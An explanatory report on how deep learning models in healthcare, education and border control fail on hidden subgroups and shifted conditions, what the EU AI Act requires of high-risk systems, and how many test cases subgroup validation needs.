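# Reliability of deep learning in healthcare, education and border control: predicting where models fail and guarding against it

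## Why a good average score can hide where a model fails

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples rather than written rules. Hospitals use deep learning models to help read X-rays and mammograms, schools and exam boards use them to score written answers and flag students at risk of failing, and border authorities use them to compare travellers' faces with passport photographs. Developers commonly sum up a model's quality in one average, such as the share of test cases it gets right. A model with a high average can still fail consistently on one age group, one hospital or one type of camera.

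### From examples to a decision

A deep neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an X-ray, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. Developers train the network on examples paired with the right answer, or label. A loss function measures how far each output is from its label, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. After many passes through the examples, the outputs closely match the labels. This match alone is little evidence that the network will work on new cases, because a large network can memorise its training examples.

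Developers therefore hold some data back from training. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) put 70% of the patients from two hospital systems into a training set, 10% into a tuning set for choosing settings, and 20% into a test set that played no part in training. A score on the test set estimates performance on future patients only if those patients resemble the ones in the test set.

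A model usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the decision threshold above which the score counts as a positive finding. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this choice with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10% for advanced rather than conservative surgery, based on the medical judgement that up to nine unnecessary advanced operations are acceptable for each one that a patient needs. Clinicians from different countries consider thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable.

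Van Calster and colleagues applied the 10% threshold to 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The last column of the table shows the results we would expect in a clinic where only 10% of tumours were malignant, if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

| Measure | Meaning | In the study (49% malignant) | With 10% malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of malignant tumours that the model puts above the threshold | 414 of 434 = 95% | 95% |
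| Specificity | Share of benign tumours that it puts below the threshold | 296 of 460 = 64% | 64% |
| Precision | Share of tumours above the threshold that are malignant | 414 of 578 = 72% | 23% |
| Accuracy | Share of all tumours on the correct side | 710 of 894 = 79% | 67% |
| Average calibration | Malignant tumours observed, divided by the number that the probabilities imply | 1.23 | Unknown without new data |

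Precision is more useful than sensitivity or specificity to a doctor with a positive result, because it is the share of positive results that are correct. The other two are calculated from the true condition, which nobody knows at the moment of decision. Precision falls from 72% to 23% because of a distribution shift, i.e., a difference between the data on which developers built and tested a model and the data it processes in use. Only the share of malignant tumours changes in this calculation. *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions* cautions that a different mix of patients or different recording conditions may change sensitivity and specificity as well, and this also applies to tumour classification.

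A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the outcome occurs. For example, 80% of the tumours to which it gives an 80% probability of malignancy are malignant. 23% more tumours were malignant than ADNEX predicted, so its probabilities were too low on average.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not involve a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but no woman would reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

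### Failures and failure regions

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, any wrong answer is a failure. An exam mark needs a looser standard, since two competent examiners may differ by a point. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, offer a definition that covers both cases, as the basis for a search method that uses reinforcement learning. A model fails under conditions C if

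Δ( m(y_human), m(y) | C ) > ε

Here y is the model's output, y_human is the output that a person expects, m is a function that scores an output, Δ is the gap between the two scores, and ε is a tolerance of zero or more. If examiners give an essay 14 points, a model gives it 10, and the exam board tolerates a difference of 2, the model has failed on that essay under the conditions of the test, for example handwritten scripts scanned at low resolution. The definition includes the conditions because the same model may do well on typed scripts.

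A failure region is a describable set of inputs or conditions on which a model errs much more often than elsewhere. The usual formal test, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, write it, is

E[ℓ | S] − E[ℓ] > τ

A model underperforms on a subgroup S when its mean error ℓ within S exceeds its mean error over all cases by more than a chosen margin τ. Researchers often look for such subgroups among the slices of a dataset, which are subsets whose members share an attribute, such as the same scanner type or age group.

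This definition requires a "describable" set so that staff can recognise in advance which cases belong to it, as they can with "portable X-rays from the emergency department". The set of all cases that a model got wrong has an error rate of 100%, but nobody can tell whether the next patient belongs to it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a fixed margin is difficult to choose, and that a high error rate in a subgroup may reflect noisy grouping rather than a systematic weakness.

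### The arithmetic of hiding

Suppose a model is tested on 10,000 cases, 400 of which belong to a subgroup. It gets 240 of those 400 right (60%) and 9,260 of the other 9,600 (about 96.5%), so its overall accuracy is 95%. The subgroup makes up 4% of the cases but accounts for 160 of the 500 errors, nearly a third. Its error rate is 40%, compared with 5% overall.

None of this changes the average much, because the average weights each group by its size. Each percentage point of accuracy lost in the subgroup lowers overall accuracy by 0.04 points. A model that was wrong on all 400 cases in the subgroup would still score 92.6% overall.

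The average also depends on the mix of cases the model receives. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a model's probability of failure as the long-run share of wrong responses when inputs arrive according to a given process. If that process changes, so does the probability, even though the model stays the same. At a site where the weak subgroup made up 30% of cases, the model in the example would be right about 85.5% of the time.

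The same pattern appears in real data. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested a network for detecting enlarged hearts on 22,281 chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 87%, but its sensitivity was 47%, meaning it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. Accuracy was still high because most of the X-rays did not show an enlarged heart. Across groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and camera position, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%. When an algorithm grouped similar images instead, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%. In the worst of these groups, which a routine breakdown by sex and age would not have exposed, the network called almost every image positive, so it found 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the images without one.

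Even a good AUC in every group does not rule out a problem. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) compared race groups within each of two hospitals across 117 chest X-ray models and found no statistically significant race difference in AUC in any model. But when all groups had the same decision threshold, the false positive rate (the share of images without the finding that a model calls positive) differed significantly between race groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false positives per 100 images without the finding. Two groups with the same AUC can differ in this way if a model gives one group higher scores overall. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before anyone retrains the model.

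### Four causes

One cause of failure regions is a shortage of training examples. A rare group contributes little to the total loss, as it does to the average score, so training does little to correct errors on it. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cites skin-disease models that perform noticeably worse on dark skin, which was under-represented in their training data. *Tutorial* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019), a short guide to reliable machine learning, recommends measuring performance on the relevant subgroups and collecting more representative data.

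A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but has no causal connection to the condition. The documented examples in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) include surgeons' pen marks on photographs of skin, chest drains on X-rays and the make of an MRI scanner. Training on more data of the same kind will not stop a model from relying on a shortcut.

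In an early case from medical imaging, Zech and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were labelled as pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Their network reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from these two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking these held-out images by source alone gave an AUC of 0.861, so much of the higher score required no medical knowledge. A separate network identified the source of Mount Sinai and NIH images more than 99.9% of the time, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

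Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources. With equal pneumonia rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the original sources and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the original sources and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Strengthening the shortcut therefore improved the model's score on the original sources while making it less accurate elsewhere. Testing at another hospital exposed the problem here, but it will not always do so. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that an external test was not enough to show that a model relied on signs of disease.

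Wrong or ambiguous labels are harder to notice, because models are often tested against those same labels. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) describes how programs extract the labels of large public X-ray collections from radiologists' written reports. In one case, the program labelled an image as pneumonia although the report's conclusion was "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* (Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues, 2025) compared two such programs on the same reports from a Boston hospital. The programs gave different labels for an enlarged heart in 39.1% of the X-ray studies.

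Label errors can also harm one group more than others. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) relabelled a quarter of the positive cases in one group as negative and trained disease classifiers on the result. When the images gave only weak clues to group membership, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the other group's correct labels largely made up for the errors. When the images showed group membership clearly, as chest X-rays show sex, the errors mainly harmed the mislabelled group.

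Finally, a model can fail when conditions change, such as when a hospital buys new scanners, a school adopts a new syllabus or an airport moves its cameras. Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Robustness*, describe performance "cliffs", where a seemingly incidental change causes a steep drop with little warning. Not every change does harm, though. When Chandrashekar and colleagues moved a model from hospital inpatients to veterans attending outpatient clinics, the AUC showed no significant change for 12 of 14 labels. For one of the other two, a widening of the central part of the chest, it fell from 0.727 to 0.519, which is close to guessing. An average over all 14 labels would have hidden this drop.

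### Three questions and the role of guardrails

An organisation that wants to rely on a model needs to know which groups it fails on, how accurate it will be in a new place, and whether an individual prediction is wrong. Each of these questions needs different data and methods.

To find the groups a model handles badly, testers need cases with known answers and a way to sort them into groups. A new site usually lacks those answers, at least at first, and results from elsewhere are a rough guide at best. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of AI for breast screening and found an average AUC of 0.890. The 95% range for the AUC in a new setting was 0.731 to 0.960, and the paper concludes that each screening programme needs its own validation before deployment.

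Individual predictions are judged one input at a time, while the model is in use. Many systems attach a confidence score to each prediction, a number meant to be higher when the prediction is right. Saria and Subbaswamy describe two other checks: whether the new case is close to the training examples, and whether the model was accurate on the nearest ones. A silent failure is a wrong prediction that no score or check flags as doubtful.

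Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. In the example of 10,000 cases, the model is still correct for three in five patients in the weak subgroup, so knowing that a patient belongs to it is not enough to tell whether that patient's prediction is wrong. A hospital that correctly expects 95% accuracy overall still does not know how accurate the model is on the 400 cases in that subgroup.

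An organisation can use the results of such tests to build guardrails, which are checks or limits outside the model that block, reroute or restrict its decisions. For example, software might reject blurred photographs before the model processes them, or withhold an answer with a low confidence score and pass the case to a person. Users sometimes lack the access they need to set such limits. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, which compared two commercial products, had to use the manufacturers' default thresholds because probability scores and adjustable settings were not available for both products.

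### Who bears the error

In healthcare, models mark suspicious areas on scans, sort urgent cases from routine ones and help decide whom to recall after screening. When a model is wrong, the patient suffers the consequences. Ciurescu and colleagues point out that in breast screening, a missed cancer shows up later, when it is worse, while a false alarm can lead to more imaging, a biopsy, anxiety and cost.

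In education, models score exam answers and pick out students who seem likely to fail or drop out. A student who is marked too low can lose a place on a course. A struggling student whom the model misses may get no help, and a teacher may expect less of a student whom it wrongly flags.

Border agencies use models to check whether a face matches a passport photograph and to select which travellers officers should examine more closely. If the model fails to match a genuine traveller, that person is delayed and questioned, and may miss a flight. If it matches the wrong person, someone may enter on another person's passport, harming the passport's owner and the public. Travellers, students and patients have no say in the choice of threshold. The EU's AI Act classes many of these uses as high-risk.

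## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act is an EU regulation that has been in force since August 2024. Apart from its bans, its strictest duties concern the systems it classes as high-risk. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, also have duties. They are typically hospitals, exam boards and border agencies. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

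### Two routes into the high-risk class

The first route is through product safety law. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and if that law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. Annex I includes the EU regulation on medical devices. Software used to detect disease in X-rays is usually a medical device. Device law requires an independent assessment for most such software, so most diagnostic AI is high-risk.

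The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. An AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it serves only purposes such as convenience, service efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety. Software that sets a scanner's radiation dose would therefore count, while software that books appointments for the scanner would not. The route also excludes products that need independent assessment only because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference. The narrower definition does not affect diagnostic software that is itself the medical device.

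The second route is a list of uses in Annex III. The table paraphrases the entries for education and for migration and border control, based on the text of 27 July 2026 reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. The border entries apply only to systems used by or on behalf of public authorities or EU bodies.

| Point | Listed use |
|---|---|
| 3(a) | Deciding on access or admission to education or training, or assigning people to institutions |
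| 3(b) | Evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning |
| 3(c) | Assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to enter |
| 3(d) | Monitoring students during tests and detecting forbidden behaviour |
| 7(a) | Polygraphs and similar tools |
| 7(b) | Assessing the risk, such as a security, health or irregular migration risk, that a person poses who has entered a member state or intends to |
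| 7(c) | Helping to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and related complaints, including the reliability of evidence |
| 7(d) | Detecting, recognising or identifying people, except for the verification of travel documents |

Exam scoring clearly belongs under 3(b), and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives it as an example of a high-risk use. Software that flags students who may drop out has no entry of its own. It would probably fall under 3(b) or 3(c) if a school used the predictions to judge a student's learning or to decide which courses the student may take. The case for including it is weaker if a prediction only prompts a tutor to offer help.

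Searching for an unknown face among many stored ones is identification, which point 7(d) covers, while comparing a traveller's face with their passport photograph is verification. Point 1(a), on remote biometric identification, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, and point 7(d) excludes the verification of travel documents. A passport gate that only compares travellers with their passport photographs therefore appears to fall outside the high-risk class, although the Act does not specify whether verifying a document includes checking its holder's face.

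Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services and systems that triage emergency patients. When a system qualifies as high-risk through both Annex III and product law, its provider follows the assessment procedure in the product law.

A listed use is not always high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, if it meets one of four conditions:

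- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- it detects departures from earlier decision patterns, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review
- it does preparatory work for one of the listed assessments

The Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks a teacher's finished marks for departures from that teacher's usual pattern. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing their data to evaluate personal aspects such as performance, health or behaviour. Software that gives each student or traveller a risk score would normally do this. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database.

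The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission scheduled the final version for the end of 2026.

### The duties and the evidence that would meet them

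The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so no authority has had to decide how much evidence is enough, and providers have to work this out from the Act's wording.

**Risk management (Article 9).** *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes risk management under the Act as a continuous process throughout a system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, address them, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18, an issue that always arises with school software.

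A good risk file would name each kind of case where the model is known to fail, estimate how often it will occur and how much harm an error would do, and record the countermeasure. For a chest X-ray model, one entry might cover portable X-rays from the emergency department and set a minimum sensitivity for them. The entry's date matters because a provider that has already seen the results can always choose a minimum that the model meets.

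**Representative data (Article 10).** Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must suit the groups, place and setting for which the system is intended. The provider must also examine the data for bias and gaps. As evidence, the provider could compare the test set with the expected patients, students or travellers by site, device, age and language, and list the groups that have few cases. Specialists should also recheck a sample of the labels, because labelling programs can label the same report differently.

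Testing by group often requires sensitive data such as ethnic origin, which EU data protection law normally forbids organisations to process. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added, allows this processing where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The organisation must restrict access to the data, share them with nobody else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The permission previously covered only providers, but deployers may now use it too, although they don't have to. A hospital can therefore check a purchased model across ethnic groups among its own patients.

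**Disclosure (Article 13).** The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. They must also give performance for specific groups "when appropriate". In the example of 10,000 cases, instructions that gave only the overall accuracy of 95% would omit the weak subgroup, even if the provider knew of it. Better instructions would describe the subgroup in terms staff can recognise, give its error rates at the recommended decision threshold, and explain how to handle such cases.

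A provider that never looked for groups on which its system performs poorly has less to disclose. Article 9 is the main protection against this because it requires providers to look for foreseeable risks. The 2026 amendment also addresses knowledge that could be lost when one company repurposes another's system. A firm that turns another company's system into a high-risk one, for instance by selling a general image classifier for diagnosis, becomes its provider. The original provider must then tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly specified that the system must not be made high-risk.

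**Human oversight (Article 14).** The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and override or stop it. The deployer must give this task to people with the necessary competence and training. How well oversight works in practice has to be tested. A provider could run trials in which staff receive some deliberately wrong outputs, and report how many they catch. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for border control if they consider it disproportionate.

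**Accuracy and robustness (Article 15).** A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. It must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its surroundings. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. The full text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy from the original test data to altered or shifted data, so a smaller drop means a more robust model.

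For an X-ray model, the evidence could include results from hospitals that supplied no training data, results on degraded images, and a monitoring plan that specifies how far accuracy can fall before someone must act. Nolte and colleagues also argue that the Article requires providers to assess each component, because the Act regulates whole systems while most research tests only models. On that reading, the provider of a face-matching system would have to test the camera and the image-quality filter as well as the network.

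**Technical documentation (Annex IV).** Point 3 of this annex is the closest match to the idea of a failure region. The documentation must give the overall expected accuracy and the degree of accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), understands this to include known limitations and error margins, with separate figures for groups or contexts where relevant. Other points require dated and signed test reports, an account of potentially discriminatory effects, and reasons why the chosen metrics suit the system.

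An overall average alone therefore cannot satisfy Annex IV. The annex does not name the groups that providers must report on. Because it refers to groups of people, a weakness tied to a scanner model or to blurred images fits better under the "circumstances" that Article 13 requires providers to disclose. Providers prepare the Annex IV file for authorities and independent assessors. Hospitals and schools rely on the instructions for use, which must include group results only "when appropriate".

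### The dispute over numerical minimums

None of these provisions sets a minimum score. Article 15, for example, does not specify a minimum sensitivity for a cancer detector or a maximum error for an exam marker. Under Article 8, the appropriate level of performance depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

The case for letting the required level of performance depend on context is that errors have different consequences in different settings. Clinicians disagree about the right decision threshold even for a single ovarian tumour model. A single legal minimum would override their judgement, and it would also have to suit exam marking and visa applications. A minimum also needs a metric, and a poorly chosen one can allow a bad system to pass. The heart model that Bissoto and colleagues tested would have met a legal minimum of 85% accuracy, although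 it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. Figures written into legislation also become outdated quickly, so EU product law usually states general requirements and leaves the details to technical standards, which are easier to revise.

Supporters of fixed minimums can point out that the provider currently chooses the metric, decides what level is appropriate and, for most listed uses, assesses its own compliance. The European Parliament and Council note that, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently come under the bodies that carry out independent assessments, so no such body examines an exam-scoring model or a traveller risk score before it goes into use. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may appear more robust under some accuracy metrics than others, and they cite research on "fairness hacking", or choosing favourable fairness metrics. They also quote the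 impact assessment in which the Commission justified the requirements partly by the need to make "substandard operators" improve. A provider that can call its own weak result appropriate has little reason to improve. A common minimum would also give a student or traveller something definite to cite in a complaint.

Nolte and colleagues criticise the Act as vague because it leaves "robustness", "accuracy" and "lifecycle" undefined. They also find an apparent conflict in Article 15, whose first paragraph requires an "appropriate" level of robustness while the fourth requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". They propose treating the first as a general principle and the fourth as its specific meaning for robustness, so that a provider must do as much as the system's purpose, the state of the art and the Act's other requirements allow. "Consistent" performance could mean that accuracy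 varies little over time, but how little depends on the context. They want standards and Commission guidelines to explain how to choose a metric and measure consistency, but they do not call for fixed minimums.

The heart model shows why a single minimum for all high-risk systems would be a poor rule. Separate minimums for each use are easier to defend. A standard for chest X-ray software could specify the metrics, require results for each group and set a minimum for the group with the worst results. Whoever writes the standard would still have to weigh missed disease against false alarms, but they would do so once and in public, instead of leaving each provider to decide privately.

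### Application dates and the missing standards

The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under product law. The original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay on the grounds that standards were late and national authorities were set up late. The law firm White & Case cautions in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the extra time does not materially reduce the work needed to comply.

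Many older systems will stay outside the Act for longer. A system already on the market before the relevant date must meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company that lawfully sells even one copy of an X-ray model in July 2028 can therefore keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A failure region can appear without any design change, for example when a hospital buys new scanners, and nothing in the transition rule suggests that this would end the exemption. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The EU's large border databases have separate transition rules.

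The duties for medical devices are also uncertain. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 for the products concerned, provided this does not reduce the overall level of protection.

Harmonised standards would answer many of the open questions about measurement. They are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, authorities presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed the first deadline in April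 2025 and a second that August.

By the October update there was one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems of AI providers. It concerns how a company organises its work, so it cannot determine what level of accuracy is appropriate. The other standards were still in development, including the one on accuracy and robustness, which AESIA identified in December 2025 as the draft prEN 18229-2. Committees can split or renumber drafts before adoption.

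### What the Spanish agency expects in the meantime

AESIA's accuracy guide, revised on 10 December 2025, shows what one authority considers good practice until the standard is available. It was developed from a Spanish pilot scheme in which companies and officials worked through the Act's requirements together. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the 2026 amendment.

AESIA lets the provider choose the metric but expects it to justify the choice based on the system's intended purpose and the risks in the risk file. In one of its worked examples, the provider of software that classifies complaints as true or false reports collects complaints in equal proportion from every territory. The provider gives each text a unique code so that none can appear in both the training and the test set, and chooses the AUC as its metric.

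The AUC is a poor measure of the risk in the example, which is that the software treats a true complaint as false. How often that happens depends on the decision threshold, which the AUC ignores. A supervisor would learn more from the confusion matrix that the provider also supplies, which counts correct and incorrect decisions of each kind. The equal sampling makes territories easier to compare, but it means the overall score no longer estimates accuracy on incoming complaints, many of which may come from a few populous territories.

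AESIA's advice on baselines is more useful. A provider should compare its model with established ones and with a trivial one that always gives the most common answer. In the NIH collection of chest X-rays, a program that never reported pneumonia would agree with the labels 98.8% of the time. AESIA also recommends statistical tests to check that differences between models are not due to chance, with a correction when there are many comparisons.

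While a system is in use, AESIA wants providers to show deployers its accuracy over time and, ideally, to attach a measure of uncertainty to each output. If the system cannot guarantee the minimum accuracy the provider has set, it should alert a person. Deployers should train staff to recognise when accuracy is falling for a minority group. All of this depends on knowing the correct answers for recent cases, which a hospital may not have until months after a scan.

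The guide also recommends a model card, a short structured description of the model, in addition to the documentation the Act requires. The card should show whether errors fall disproportionately on some subgroups and explain the choice of decision threshold. AESIA acknowledges that, without a standard format, a card's reliability depends on who writes it. The card should also report the uncertainty of each figure, for example as a confidence interval. This helps readers judge the figures themselves, because a subgroup result based on a few dozen cases will have a visibly wide interval.

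## How many test cases are enough, and for which groups

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against thresholds set beforehand, but it does not specify how many test cases they need. The number depends on how low an error rate the provider wants to demonstrate, and for how many groups. A test set large enough to estimate the overall error rate is often far too small to estimate the rate for individual groups.

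### Planning from the intended use

The provider of a chest X-ray model would first list the patient groups and settings the model will be used for, such as age groups, hospitals, scanner types and portable machines. To find failure regions that nobody thought to list, the provider would need other methods that search labelled data.

Each listed group then needs a limit on the most harmful type of error. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) is a procedure for checking clinical risk models across patient groups. For sepsis warnings, it uses the missed-case rate at a fixed alarm rate, because a late warning can be fatal.

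Suppose the provider expects an error rate of p in a group and wants to measure it to within d either way, with 95% confidence. The number of cases needed is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Halving the margin d therefore takes four times as many cases. Only cases that can show the error count towards n, which for sensitivity means the positive cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives 170 positive cases for an expected sensitivity of 80%, which works out to a margin of about 6 points. If 10% of portable X-rays show the disease, the provider needs about 1,700 portable X-rays to find 170 positive cases.

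Under the rule in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a system passes if its observed failure rate is below the maximum by more than the margin d. A model whose true failure rate is only just within the maximum will therefore usually fail. For example, if the maximum miss rate is 10% and the test contains 200 X-rays with the disease, the model may miss at most 12 of them (6%), because with 13 misses the 95% upper limit exceeds 10%. A model with a true miss rate of 5% would pass about 80% of the time. A model with a true miss rate of 8% is also acceptable but would pass only about 18% of the time, so its provider should plan a larger test.

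Checking calibration can take more cases than checking the AUC. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) calculates the sample size for a new test of a model that predicts which COVID-19 inpatients will deteriorate. Estimating the AUC precisely enough required 347 patients, but the calibration slope, which shows whether the predicted probabilities are too extreme or too moderate, required 949. A common rule of thumb, at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, would have required 233 patients.

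Riley and colleagues also simulated testing a perfectly calibrated model on only 100 patients. Among patients whose predicted probability was below 5%, the estimated frequency of deterioration ranged from about 0 to 30%. All these figures are for a single population, so a provider that wanted the precision of the 949-patient test in each of six groups would need about 5,700 patients.

### What a test without failures proves

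Some failures are so serious that the plan allows none in the test, such as clearing an X-ray that shows a collapsed lung. A clean result still does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

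The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So 300 cases without a failure support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, and 3,000 support 0.1%. Drug safety specialists use the same "rule of three" for side effects that did not occur in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also applies to age and sex groups within the trial.

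Many tests of AI systems are too small to show that a failure rate is below 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of prompts for checking whether language models give harmful answers. Seven were large enough to support a limit of 1%, but none could support 0.1%. One set has 313 prompts, and a model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts would complete it without a failure 73.1% of the time.

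One failure raises the number of cases needed to support a 1% limit on the failure rate from 299 to 473, and a second raises it to 628. The plan should specify in advance whether testers may add cases after a failure. If they can keep adding cases until the result looks good enough, a bad model is more likely to pass.

The bound also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same conditions as future use. Errors on images of the same patient tend to occur together. If 300 patients supply ten images each, and errors on the same patient's images have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 images provide about as much information as 545 independent ones.

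### Getting enough cases from a small group

If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample needs about 150,000 cases to include 3,000 from that group. In stratified sampling, testers first sort the cases by group and then draw a set number from each. If they draw 3,000 from the small group and 3,000 from everyone else, specialists have to label 6,000 cases instead of 150,000.

*Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) describes this equal split and estimates the overall error rate by weighting each group's result by its share of the population. But if error rates are similar in both groups, the 6,000 cases measure the overall rate only about as precisely as a random sample of 3,100 would.

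Stratified sampling is also limited by the number of cases available. A hospital that takes 20,000 X-rays a year gets only 400 from the small group, so it would need seven and a half years to collect 3,000. The provider can pool images from several hospitals or use older ones, but these may differ from the images the model will process. If nobody has recorded the attribute that defines the group, such as skin tone, someone has to record it before the sample can be drawn.

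Sutariya and Petersen (2025) present *meval*, a toolbox for comparing a medical model's performance across groups. They wanted 35 positive images for each of 11 labels in each of five race groups, but even a collection of 41,168 chest X-rays had too few for some combinations. If a model got all 35 images right for a combination, the upper limit on its miss rate would still be about 8%.

A tester who wants the most precise overall average would instead use Neyman allocation, which samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the spread of its results. *TS-Neyman* (2026) adapts this method for when the spread is not known in advance. With an error rate of 40% in the small group and 4% elsewhere, only about 290 of the 6,000 cases would come from the small group, far too few to show that a serious failure is rare there.

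*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes reweighting existing test cases to match the expected mix of conditions. This corrects the average result but adds no information about conditions with few or no cases.

### Uncertain results and false alarms

The table shows how the uncertainty shrinks as a group grows, for a model that gets 90% of its test cases right.

| Cases in the group | Correct | 95% confidence interval for accuracy |
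|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 89% to 91% |

These are Wilson intervals, which Sutariya and Petersen use for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, as do Bissoto and colleagues. The simpler formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, can fail badly in small groups. If a model gets all 20 cases right, the simpler formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

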